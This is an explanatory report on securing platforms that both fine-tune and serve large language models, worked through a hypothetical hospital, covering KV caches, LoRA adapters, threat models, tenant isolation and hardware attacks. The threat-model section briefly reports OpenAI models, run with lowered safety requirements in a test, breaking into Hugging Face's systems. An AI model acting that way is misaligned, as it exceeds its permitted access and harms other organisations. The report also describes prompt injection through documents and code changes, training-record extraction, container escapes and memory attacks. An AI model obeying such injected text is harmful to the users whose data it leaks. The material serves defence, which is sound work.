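# Security of platforms that train and serve large language models: data leakage, instruction attacks and model encryption

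## What a combined training and serving platform is

A large language model continues a text one fragment at a time, using billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set by training on very large amounts of writing. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Most organisations take a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own data. They then serve the model by running it to answer users' requests. A combined platform uses one set of machines and software for both training and serving. Securing it means keeping users' text, training records and weights away from people with no right to them, and preventing outsiders from using text to take control of the model.

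This report uses an invented hospital group as its example throughout. The group has one server with eight accelerators, which are chips built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's work. The server holds a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. Two departments, the wards and the billing office, use the server. Each is a tenant, meaning a customer or department that shares the platform with others. The server answers their requests during the day and fine-tunes the model on 50,000 patient notes at night. The platform operator is whoever runs the server, including administrators with privileged access. The model owner, who holds the rights to the weights and wants them kept secret, may be the hospital group or an outside company.

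### One request

A ward doctor pastes in a patient's record and asks for a discharge summary. This text is the prompt. The serving software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list.

The model then processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill. At every layer it computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which it will need again for every later token. The platform keeps them in memory so that it need not recompute them, and this store is the KV cache. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

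2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number.

A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, the keys and values it stores take up 320 KiB per token. A patient record of 4,096 tokens therefore leaves 1.25 GiB of these intermediate results in memory, all derived from the record.

The model then produces the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. Each step reads the entire cache and adds one entry to it. For a 500-token answer, the steps together read about 660 GiB, so the cache must stay in fast memory, in a form the accelerator can use immediately.

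Serving software used to discard the cache when the request ended, but many systems now keep it. If two requests begin with the same text, such as a page of standing instructions from the hospital, the second can reuse the cached results for that page. This technique is called prefix caching. *Tutti* (2026) reports that it can cut the cost per token by up to about 90%, which is why operators want it. To free accelerator memory, the software may also move older cache entries to the server's main memory or solid-state disks. Data derived from a patient's record can therefore remain on the server for hours after the request ends.

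The platform turns the output tokens back into text, returns the summary, and usually writes a log entry with the time, the user, the prompt and the answer. A hospital needs this log to find out who asked what about which patient, but the log also holds a second copy of the patient's record.

### One night's fine-tuning

At night the software loads the 50,000 notes from the data store, splits them into tokens and runs them through the model in batches. At each position in a note, the model predicts the next token, and the software measures the prediction's error against the actual token. A backward pass through the layers then calculates how a small change in each trainable number would change the error, and the software adjusts those numbers slightly to reduce it.

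Adjusting all 70 billion weights this way would take far more memory than serving does, because the software must hold extra values for every weight it trains. The usual solution is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). As *DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the software freezes the original weight matrix W, which has d rows and k columns. It then trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is much smaller than d or k. The model computes with W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and columns and r is 16, W contains about 67 million numbers, and A and B together contain about 262,000, or one for every 256 in W.

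The trained pairs of thin matrices form an adapter, a small file that the platform loads alongside the main model. The hospital tests the new adapter on notes held back from training, then puts it into service in the morning. The wards and the billing office can each have their own adapter. Current serving engines can process requests for different adapters in one batch, with a single pass through the shared frozen weights.

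So the night's work ends in a file much smaller than 140 GB, and easier to copy, whose every number depends on patient notes.

### What changes when one machine does both

Operators combine training and serving mainly to save money. They buy enough accelerators for the busiest minutes, so part of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. Chen and colleagues found that average load on a coding-assistant service run by the software company Nutanix was about 60% of capacity, a pattern that held across six months of records. Their system, DeltaServe, uses the idle capacity for fine-tuning. On the Nutanix traffic, it completed 39% more fine-tuning than a set-up that reserved a separate accelerator for that work, while still meeting every response-time target. Some of the researchers work at Nutanix, but the economic argument hardly depends on the exact figure.

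The first half of a LoRA training step, the forward pass, is the same computation as prefill, except that the software must save intermediate results for the backward pass. DeltaServe therefore puts training samples in the same batch as live requests. It saves the samples' intermediate results in shared accelerator memory, where a second process reads them and computes the update. This matters for security because, if the hospital ran its server this way, a note from the training set and a question from the billing office could pass through one chip in the same few milliseconds, separated by software bookkeeping.

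The hospital's simpler timetable, serving by day and training by night, avoids mixed batches but not the other risks of sharing a machine. If the hospital had bought two separate systems, an intruder on the training system would find patient notes but no live users, and an intruder on the serving system would find live prompts but not the archive of 50,000 notes. On the combined machine, the weights, notes, logs and cache sit on the same disks or pass through the same accelerators, and the same few administrators can reach all of them, so one stolen administrator password may expose everything.

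Combining training and serving also creates a path from users back into the model. Logs of real requests are useful for training because they show what users actually ask. NVIDIA's Data Flywheel Blueprint is a ready-made design that collects prompts and answers from a model in service, fine-tunes candidate models on them with LoRA, then evaluates and deploys the candidates. According to NVIDIA's announcement, the retraining and redeployment can start automatically. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how Cursor, a code editor company, trains its coding model on live user interactions and produces a new version every five hours.

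A prompt typed at the hospital on Monday can therefore affect the answers other people get on Tuesday. If a billing clerk pastes in a bank statement, or a user deliberately enters false medical advice, that text may become training data. A rule that covers only the official data store, with its 50,000 notes, does not cover data that enters through prompts.

### What vendors sell, and who controls the hardware

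Few hospitals would assemble such a platform from parts. Many organisations in China instead buy a large-model appliance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, describes these appliances in detail in its October 2025 report, *大模型一体机应用研究报告* (roughly, "Research report on the use of large-model appliances"). The report defines the appliance as a highly integrated system that packages hardware, software, models and applications, and is usually installed privately for one organisation.

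CAICT divides appliances by the work they do. An inference-only appliance runs a finished model to produce answers, and is designed for quick responses and low energy use. A training-and-inference appliance also fine-tunes models, with one scheduler managing both jobs. It needs more memory and much faster links between machines. CAICT says these links usually run at 200 to 400 gigabits per second for training and 10 to 100 for inference. This second kind of appliance is an integrated platform sold as a package. CAICT recommends it for government, finance and medicine, where records are the most sensitive and must stay on site. CTyun, China Telecom's cloud business, markets its own version to the same sectors.

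In CAICT's survey of vendors, 34.0% sold only inference appliances, 17.0% sold only training-and-inference appliances, and 48.9% sold both. CAICT concludes that inference appliances dominate, although about two thirds of the vendors sold training-and-inference appliances. The survey counted companies, not machines sold, so it does not show how many customers fine-tune models on the appliances they bought. CAICT does not state the sample size, but it was probably small. The percentages fit 16, 8 and 23 companies out of 47, and CAICT counted nearly a hundred vendors in the market at the time.

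In the same survey, 89.4% of vendors preinstalled openly published models, and the other 10.6% relied on closed models alone. When the main model is public, its 140 GB of weights are not secret, so the file worth stealing is the adapter that the customer trained on its own records.

An appliance is one of several ways to get such a platform. CAICT's *大模型推理优化关键技术及应用实践研究报告* (2026), a later study of how to serve models efficiently, also lists private platforms, models rented as a service, and combinations of these. For security, the main difference is who controls the hardware.

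| Form | Where the hardware stands | Who has administrator access | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance on the customer's premises | Customer's building | Customer's staff, and often the vendor's support engineers | Departments of one organisation |
| Private cluster | Customer's building or elsewhere | Customer, a contractor, or both | Departments of one organisation |
| Rented cloud service | Provider's data centre | Provider's staff | Usually many unrelated customers |

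An outside company can run a private cloud, even on the customer's own site. NIST's *Private cloud*, from the US standards institute, defines a private cloud as one for the exclusive use of one organisation, but allows a third party to own, manage and operate it, on or off the premises. In December 2025 AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud company, announced AI Factories, for which the customer supplies floor space and electricity and AWS installs and runs the machines. The data never leave the customer's site. AWS states that it designed the hardware so that nobody, including AWS, can access the customer's workloads, but a buyer would want a way to check that claim.

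The hypothetical hospital keeps its server in its own basement, but if the vendor's engineers can log in remotely to install updates, they are also among the people who control it.

### Encryption, signatures and the three states of data

Encryption is the standard way to protect data from people who can reach the disk or network but should not read what is there. It scrambles the data with a key, in effect a long random number, and the result is unreadable without the right key. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble, and is fast enough for a 140 GB weight file. Public-key encryption uses two matching keys, so that anyone can scramble a message with the public key but only the holder of the private key can read it. Public-key encryption is slower, so systems commonly use it to agree on or send a symmetric key, which then encrypts the data. With either method, the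 data is protected only if the key needed to unscramble it stays secret. If the hospital stores that key on the same server as the encrypted weights, a thief who takes only the disk with the weights cannot read them, but an administrator with access to both can.

A digital signature makes tampering detectable. The signer computes a short fingerprint of a file and uses a private key to turn it into a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. The nightly job can sign each new adapter, and the serving software can refuse to load any adapter that fails the check, as it would if even one byte had changed. A signature doesn't keep the adapter secret or show that its content is good. If someone slipped false notes into the training data, the hospital would get a bad adapter with a valid signature.

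How far encryption helps depends on what is happening to the data. Security engineers distinguish data at rest (in storage), data in transit (moving over a network) and data in use (being processed). The doctor's prompt passes through all three states within seconds. It crosses the hospital network, the accelerators process it, and the log stores a copy. Encrypting the network connection and the log is routine, but keeping the prompt encrypted during processing is harder. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) note in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft NIST report, that cloud systems typically encrypt data at rest and in transit but decrypt them for processing.

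Ordinary serving needs that decryption because the model computes on the unencrypted values. Huawei (2025), in a white paper on its own security products, says that a cloud service must access the user's request unencrypted to run the model, and that the provider's privileged access is then a risk the user cannot control. The weights on the server in the hospital's basement are also exposed. Even if they are encrypted on disk, they are readable in accelerator memory for as long as the server is answering questions, along with the KV cache and any prompts in progress. Protecting the weights and prompts during use requires either a trusted execution environment, which is special hardware meant to keep even administrators out, or methods that compute on encrypted or disguised data.

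## Listing who could attack what

Whether the hospital needs special hardware depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. Hardware that hides memory from administrators does not stop a malicious instruction in a referral letter. Security engineers choose defences using a threat model, a written list of what needs protecting, who might attack it and how each attacker could reach it.

### Drawing up the list

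The list begins with the assets, meaning anything an attacker might want to read, change or put out of action. On the hospital's server these are:

- the main model's weights and the adapters
- the 50,000 patient notes
- prompts and answers, including the copies in the KV cache and the log
- the keys that decrypt or sign everything else
- connected tools, meaning any other system the model can use, such as the patient record system or email

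Each entry should cover every copy of the asset. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, notes that insecure backups can expose weights that are well protected while the model runs. Each entry should also state the harm an attack could cause. Even a public main model belongs on the list, because a secretly altered copy could give dangerous advice.

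An attacker may not need to hold a decryption key, so permission to edit the policy that controls who may use it is also an asset. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over a model owner's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits this policy. The key service then decrypts the weights for the intruder.

The next step is to list the attackers and work out what each could reach in each of the three states of data. For the hospital, the result looks roughly like this:

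| Attacker | In storage | On the network | During processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Nothing, unless the software has a flaw | Their own traffic | Whatever the model can see or do while answering them |
| Fellow tenant | Shared logs, caches and folders with loose permissions | Their own traffic | Timing differences in shared caches; the other tenant's memory if the separation fails |
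| Author of a document the model reads | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | The rest of the prompt, and any tool the model may use |
| Administrator | Disks, logs, backups, and any keys stored beside them | Traffic once the server has decrypted it | Main memory and accelerator memory |
| Software or model supplier | Whatever its code may read | Whatever its code may send out | Prompts and weights, if its code handles them |
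| Person with physical access | Disks and backup media | Cables | Memory, with special equipment |

A conventional list of attackers would miss a person who writes a document that someone else gives to the model. This person has no account and never connects to the server, but their words reach the model when a doctor pastes in a letter from them.

An attacker can also be an AI agent. In July 2026 the model-hosting platform Hugging Face reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion to two of its own models, which it had been running with lowered safety requirements in an internal test, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Such an agent fits the table as an outside user, but the tedium of an attack is now a weaker reason to leave it off the list.

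### Three parties with secrets from one another

Administrators are on the list even if the hospital trusts its staff, because several parties with different interests may depend on the same machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify three such parties. The model owner wants to keep the weights and the model's internal design secret. The data owner, who sends the prompts, wants to keep the prompts and answers secret. The platform operator wants to host the model and the data while assuring their owners that it cannot see either. These goals conflict because someone has to run the machine that decrypts both the weights and the prompts.

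Pattern Labs and Anthropic deal with this through a threat model in which the attacker controls every machine, network and storage system outside the protected hardware, and each party treats the other two as possible attackers. This covers both a dishonest operator and an honest one whose password has been stolen. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that the operator cannot assume a tenant's program is harmless, since it may contain malicious code or try to break out into the host machine.

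The parties also distrust the program that runs inside the protected hardware, because it handles everyone's secrets unencrypted. If the model owner builds it alone, the data owner cannot rule out that it secretly copies prompts, and the model owner has the same worry about weights if the operator builds it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to inspect the source code. They also recommend a build process that each party can repeat to check that the running program matches that code.

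At the hospital, the wards and the billing office are the data owners, and the IT staff and the vendor's engineers are the operator. The main model is public, so the hospital, which owns the adapters, is the only model owner with a secret to protect. If the hospital licensed a closed model instead, the vendor would have good reason to distrust the hospital's administrators, who could copy the weights out of memory.

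Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training out of their analysis, and nightly fine-tuning makes the parties in that analysis harder to separate. Anyone in billing who can use an adapter trained on ward notes may be able to recover some of the wards' data without accessing the wards' files.

### Why one defence cannot replace another

The table below shows how well five common defences work against six attacks. "Yes" means the defence stops the attack if the hospital sets it up properly, and "partly" means it makes the attack harder or limits the damage.

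| Attack | Encrypted disks | Protected hardware | Text filter | Signed model files | Access controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a disk or backup | Yes, if the key is elsewhere | No | No | No | No |
| An administrator copies accelerator memory | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| A billing clerk opens the wards' logs | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A document carries a hidden instruction | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
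| An intruder swaps a model file | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| A user gets the model to repeat a training record | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |

Encrypting the weights does not stop an instruction attack, because the server decrypts them for normal use and the model then follows the attacker's instruction. A filter that inspects prompts cannot stop an administrator from copying memory, because copying memory does not require a prompt. Disk encryption does not stop a curious billing clerk from reading files that the clerk's account has permission to open, because the server decrypts them for that account.

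Even the strongest hardware protection leaves some risks uncovered, and NVIDIA lists those that remain in its design for confidential containers (tenant programs sealed inside protected hardware). Attestation, the signed evidence of which software is running, shows that the hospital's approved program is in place, but that program may still have flaws. The operator can also shut the service down, and applications must secure their own network connections.

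None of the five defences fully stops hidden instructions or leaks of training records. The most direct protection for training records has to come earlier, from choosing the training data and limiting how much any one record can change the model.

The rows also affect one another. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups attacks by whether they pass from data to model or from model to data, and collects cases where one attack makes another more or less likely to succeed. In some of the work it cites, planting malicious training samples made it much easier to work out whose records a model had learned from. Screening logged prompts before the nightly training on the hospital's server would therefore protect the patients in the existing notes as well as the quality of the answers.

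### Who does what when the weights are open

Some of these defences come with a hosted model, and an organisation that downloads a model instead may not notice they are missing. Microsoft and NVIDIA addressed this gap in a joint paper, which Scovetta (2026) announced on October 16 in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes the paper in detail.

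The two companies argue that open and closed models share many of the same risks, and that the difference lies in who supplies the controls. A closed model often comes with safety filters and security monitoring that the provider runs. Developers often distribute open weights as bare files, so those jobs pass to whoever runs them. According to Help Net Security's account, the organisation then has to:

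- check where the model came from before testing how it behaves, using a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file matches the published one, and record an open risk if there is no signature
- judge the risks of its own intended use, with the help of a list of 30 risk types in five categories
- run controls that it can update quickly, such as filters on inputs and outputs, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight
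- keep watching for new model variants, changes to the sites that distribute them, new misuse techniques and newly reported flaws

The signature check comes first because behavioural tests cannot rule out tampering. A tampered model may pass every test and misbehave only when it meets a trigger its attacker chose. The companies want controls outside the model because retraining and redistributing weights can take longer than a new attack takes to spread.

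They also warn that fine-tuning can weaken a model's built-in protections while leaving its performance on ordinary tasks intact. The hospital fine-tunes every night, so a morning check that tests only the quality of discharge summaries could pass an adapter that has become easier to misuse. The safety tests have to run each morning too. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA has since released a suite of such tests, Model Risk Bench, which uses the same list of risks.

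Both companies sell products to organisations that run models, but they divide the duties according to who holds the files, so their commercial motives hardly affect the division. The division is less clear for an appliance, where a vendor has chosen an open model, installed it and perhaps added a filter. The hospital should go through the four duties with its vendor and record in the contract who is responsible for each.

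### What incident counts show

A list of possible attacks does not show how often each one happens. The best-known figures come from IBM's annual survey of data breaches. IBM (2026) found that more than 20% of the organisations it surveyed had suffered a breach targeting AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier (IBM, 2025). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) explains that all 602 organisations in the survey had been breached in some way, so these figures are not rates for organisations in general.

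The causes were mostly ordinary. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. Joos (2026) reports that in about one in five cases, the attacker came in through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. Whether the model was open or proprietary made almost no difference.

For comparison with the 92% figure, ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that only 40% of all the organisations surveyed, whether or not their AI had been attacked, used access controls on AI models and data, which leaves 60% without them. The gap between 60% and 92% suggests that the controls help, though organisations that have them probably take more care in other ways too.

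Flaws in the software follow the same pattern. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analysed 295 public security advisories for packages related to language models. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 occurrences, while command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data had 22 each. All three are old problems in conventional software, and the study found no weakness unique to language models. However, advisories record known flaws rather than attacks. In *AI agents must be given limited access to network* (Aryan, 2026), Mike Yeh, a Microsoft vice-president, said that most attacks still exploit old vulnerabilities, including some from 2020 that organisations should have patched long ago.

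The evidence on prompt injection is mixed. IBM's survey suggests that it is costly, averaging $5.89 million per incident. Only model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model, cost more, at $6.07 million. But these averages don't show how often attacks happen, and many of the best-documented cases come from researchers. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists a Microsoft flaw with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which the company patched and said nobody had exploited. It also lists a case in which an instruction hidden in a proposed code change made GitLab's coding assistant send private source code to an attacker.

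Other attacks, such as timing leaks and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data), are known mainly from laboratories. Their absence from incident counts is weak evidence that they are rare, because victims may never notice them. In IBM's 2025 survey, 8% of organisations did not know whether anyone had breached their AI systems. Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* reports that cloud providers do not fully disclose flaws they can fix without their customers' help. Public incident databases also mix security failures with other harms. The AI Incident Database, which *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) used to study 320 incidents at 47 vendors, includes cases of discrimination and misinformation.

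### Ranking five threats to the hospital

Attacks can be rated with formal methods such as DREAD, which *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) uses to score them on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. But there is so little incident data that numerical scores would look more exact than they are. Simply ranking attacks by likelihood and damage is enough to decide what to fix first.

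1. **A stolen administrator or vendor password.** Phishing was the most common way into breached organisations in IBM's 2026 survey, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. Since one such password may expose everything on the combined server, this threat is both the likeliest and the most damaging.
2. **An unpatched flaw or bad setting in the serving software or a connected application.** The damage could be almost as great, and the advisories show a steady supply of such flaws. It ranks lower because the server sits on an internal network, so an outsider usually needs a way in first.
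3. **A hidden instruction in a document.** Referral letters arrive from outside every day, so an attacker can easily reach the model. If the model only returns text to a doctor, the likely harm is a misleading summary. If the hospital lets it send email or change patient records, this threat should move up to second place.
4. **Patient details leaking through an adapter.** A billing clerk with a valid account could draw out clinical notes that the clerk has no right to see. The evidence comes mostly from research, and an attacker would probably recover scattered records and not the whole archive.
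5. **Someone reading the weights or prompts from accelerator memory.** An administrator could do this, but the same administrator can open the logs with far less effort, and a public main model is not worth stealing.

The ranking depends on the hospital's arrangements. If the hospital moved this work to a rented cloud service, people outside the hospital would administer the machine, and memory reading would rise well above fifth place. Memory reading would also rise on the hospital's own server if the vendor supplied a secret model, although the vendor would then have more to lose than the hospital.

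## Separating tenants, jobs and model files

The top threats on the hospital's list are a stolen password and an unpatched flaw. The defences against both are mostly conventional and keep the parts of the platform separate, so that an intruder who gets into one part does not get into the others. On this server, that means separating the wards from the billing office, daytime serving from nightly training, and checked model files from unchecked ones.

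### Four ways to share eight accelerators

The strongest way to divide the hardware is to give each tenant whole accelerators, with their own memory. This requires a second copy of the model. Suppose each of the hospital's eight accelerators has 80 GB of memory, for a total of 640 GB. One shared copy of the model leaves 500 GB for the KV cache, enough for about 370 patient records of 4,096 tokens at once. Two copies leave 360 GB, enough for about 270 records, and the wards can't use billing's idle accelerators at busy times.

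Some data-centre accelerators can also be split into fixed slices, each with its own share of memory and processors. NVIDIA calls this Multi-Instance GPU (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of accelerator). It suits small models, but a slice of an 80 GB chip cannot hold a 140 GB model.

With time-sharing, two tenants' programs take turns on the same chip. The driver, the software that controls the accelerator, gives each program a page table, which lists the memory that program may use. NVIDIA also offers a service that runs different users' programs on one chip at the same time (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *GPUBreach*).

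The cheapest arrangement is a single serving process that uses one copy of the weights and handles two tenants' requests in the same batches. Only that process's own tracking of which data belongs to which tenant then keeps their data apart.

| Division | What separates the tenants | Cost to the hospital | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole accelerators | Different chips and memory | Second copy of the model, less flexible capacity | Flaws in the shared host machine |
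| Hardware partition | Fixed slices of one chip | Slices too small for this model | Flaws in the host or in the partitioning |
| Time-sharing | Page tables | Second copy of the model, delays from switching | Leftover data, bit flips, timing leaks |
| Shared serving process | Software bookkeeping | Lowest | Any serious bug in the serving software, cache timing leaks |

The hospital can afford to give each tenant four whole accelerators. A larger service with hundreds of tenants usually can't, so it has to make one of the weaker arrangements safer.

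### Why containers are a weak boundary

Giving tenants separate chips offers little protection if an intruder can take over the machine that controls those chips. Operators commonly run each tenant's software in a container, which packages a program with its files and restricts what it can see of the host machine. But all containers on a machine share the host's operating-system kernel, the core software that controls the hardware. A flaw in the kernel, or in any privileged program that sets up containers, can let a tenant escape its container.

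One such program is NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects new containers to accelerators. Part of it runs on the host with full privileges, and Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how that part accepted settings from the container it was preparing. A malicious container could use one of those settings to load its own code into the privileged program and take control of the host, including every other tenant's data and models. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. It affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixed it. Keeping a server off the internet doesn't prevent this attack, because the malicious code arrives inside a container that someone at the hospital chooses to run.

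The same toolkit has since had another serious flaw. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, in versions up to 1.19.0 an attacker could change something after the toolkit had checked it but before the toolkit used it. Version 1.19.1 fixes this, and Red Hat lists no practical workaround.

A careless setting can open the same route even when the toolkit has no flaw. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) describes how an intruder driven by an AI agent broke into Langflow, a tool for building language-model applications. Inside the container, the intruder found the Docker socket, the control interface for the host's containers. A program with access to that socket can usually start a new container that can read and change the host's disks. The intruder deployed ransomware designed to encrypt model weights and training data. Its help text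 gave LoRA adapters as an example of files to add to the list of targets. The ransomware could not send data out, and a victim with offline backups could recover.

Wiz advises operators to assume that containers will fail and to put at least one stronger barrier around them, such as a virtual machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a tenant who escapes from a container inside it still has to break through the software that separates virtual machines. The hospital should put the wards, the billing office and the training job in separate virtual machines, and assign accelerators to each.

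### What earlier users leave in memory

Memory can keep a program's data after the program has finished with it. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) demonstrated this on accelerators from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. A second program on the same chip could read what a language model had left in local memory, a small, fast working area. On one AMD card, a 7-billion-parameter model leaked about 181 MB per query. The researchers used leaked weights to identify which public model was running. They then found the 4 KB input to its last layer and computed that layer themselves, recovering the victim's answer with only a few wrong words.

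NVIDIA confirmed that its devices were not affected. Other vendors began issuing patches, and programmers could protect themselves by clearing local memory at the end of each accelerator program.

Prompts can remain in the server's main memory too. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, ran 12 tenants' sessions one after another through a single serving process, with a unique random string in each prompt. When they searched the process's memory afterwards, they found 110 copies of prompts from 11 of the 12 tenants. The software had copied each prompt every time it parsed, reformatted or forwarded the text, then released the memory without erasing it.

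The researchers then changed the software to erase the KV cache and some of the other copies. This reduced the recoverable text by 69%, but prompts from 11 tenants remained. Erasing the cache changed response times by less than 0.6%, so the obstacle is finding every copy. They tested software meant mainly for personal computers, so a hospital's serving engine might leave behind more text or less.

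Ending the process is more reliable, because a modern operating system clears memory before giving it to another program. The hospital already stops serving every evening, so it can end the process then. Giving each tenant its own process, under its own operating-system account, also keeps one tenant's leftover data out of the other's process during the day.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a more direct leak in llama.cpp, a widely used serving program. In all 200 trials, a client with a valid login could restore a conversation that another tenant had saved. The software checked the client's login but not whether the conversation belonged to that client. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends attaching a tenant's identity to every request and having every component, including the cache and any document search, check it before returning data. Otherwise a billing clerk's query could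 bring up a ward document from a shared search index.

### Copied flaws and open job queues

An attacker normally needs access to the server to read another process's memory, and flaws in serving software can provide it. A model spread over several accelerators often runs as several processes that exchange messages. Some serving frameworks encoded those messages with pickle, a Python format that can carry commands as well as data, and accepted them without a password. Anyone who could reach the right network port could therefore run code on the server.

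Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces this fault through Meta's Llama Stack, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied code between projects, sometimes whole files, and SGLang's vulnerable file began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Meta fixed Llama Stack in October 2024 by switching to JSON, a format that holds only data. Fixes for vLLM and TensorRT-LLM followed in May 2025 and for Max Server in June. At the time of Oligo's account, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

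When a flaw is disclosed in one framework, the hospital should check whether its own framework uses the same code. It should also require authentication on these internal messages and keep the ports they use off the wider network. New flaws continue to appear. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (August 2026) covers vulnerabilities in Triton Inference Server, another serving program.

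Training also uses a job scheduler, which accepts programs and runs them on the accelerators. Ray, a popular open-source framework that does this, accepts jobs without a login by design, because its developers expect people to run it on an isolated network. But Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* counts more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when the company first found attackers exploiting the lack of a login.

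The Hacker News' *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet* (2025) describes how attackers submitted cryptocurrency-mining jobs, used each captured cluster to attack others, and moved on to machines not connected to the internet. They limited processor use to about 60% to avoid notice. On the hospital's server, an intruder could use the same interface to submit a job that reads all 50,000 patient notes.

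The scheduler needs its own login even when it is on an internal network that only hospital staff can reach. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* describes a later flaw, CVE-2025-62593, that let a malicious web page send commands through a visiting developer's browser to Ray on the developer's own computer or elsewhere on the local network. Attackers have exploited the flaw, which Ray 2.52.0 fixes.

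### Flipping bits in accelerator memory

Rowhammer attacks corrupt memory without relying on a software bug. Memory chips store bits as electrical charge in rows of cells. If a program activates one row fast enough and often enough, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some bits flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first demonstration on NVIDIA accelerators, with eight flips on an A6000 workstation card and none on an A100 data-centre card.

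In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues flipped a bit in their own program's page table so that the program could rewrite the table. This let it read and write any tenant's data on the GPU. They copied secret keys and model weights, then took full control of the host.

GPUBreach assumed the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was switched off. ECC stores extra bits alongside the data so the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to hammer memory much harder. With ECC off, the attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards. With ECC on, it still took control of the host through an A6000. Preparation took four days, and the attack then gained access to memory in less than two minutes.

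NVIDIA now advises combining ECC with the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory an accelerator can reach, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium. NVIDIA says this can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The GPUThor results suggest that it limits takeover but does not always block it. When ECC detected the bit flips, the researchers could take over the host only with the IOMMU off. But ECC missed one triple flip, which they used to take over the host with the IOMMU on.

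The hospital can treat this attack as a low priority. In the GPUThor tests, every card that showed bit flips used GDDR6 memory, and the researchers saw no flips on cards with the high-bandwidth memory common in data centres. An attacker must also run their own program on the accelerator, which users who only type prompts can't do. A cloud company that rents time on workstation cards to strangers has much more reason to worry.

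### Tracking who owns each piece of data

An operator who can't give each tenant separate accelerators has to make a shared serving process safer. In 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching bug showed some users the titles and histories of other people's chats. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, cite this case and demonstrate an attack that causes a similar leak. They used a known flaw in vLLM to replace the function that finds each request's part of the KV cache, so that it always returned the first user's part. Two users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves to the model. Both received a greeting addressed to Alice, because the accelerator ran only its normal operations but used her data for both requests.

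Their defence, GIFT (GPU Information Flow Tracking), takes direct control of the accelerators away from the serving software and gives it to a small program called the monitor, in its own virtual machine. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with a key that only the user and the monitor hold.
2. The serving software schedules and batches the encrypted prompts. It can do this because it needs to move the data but not read it.
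3. The monitor decrypts each prompt with its owner's key, copies it to the accelerator and records who owns that stretch of memory. If the serving software names the wrong owner, decryption fails.
4. Before each operation, the monitor applies a rule that describes how ownership passes from the inputs to the results. It refuses any operation that would mix two users' data.
5. The monitor encrypts each answer with the recorded owner's key before handing it back to the serving software.

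In the attack on Alice, the fourth step would stop the accelerator from using Alice's cache to answer Bob.

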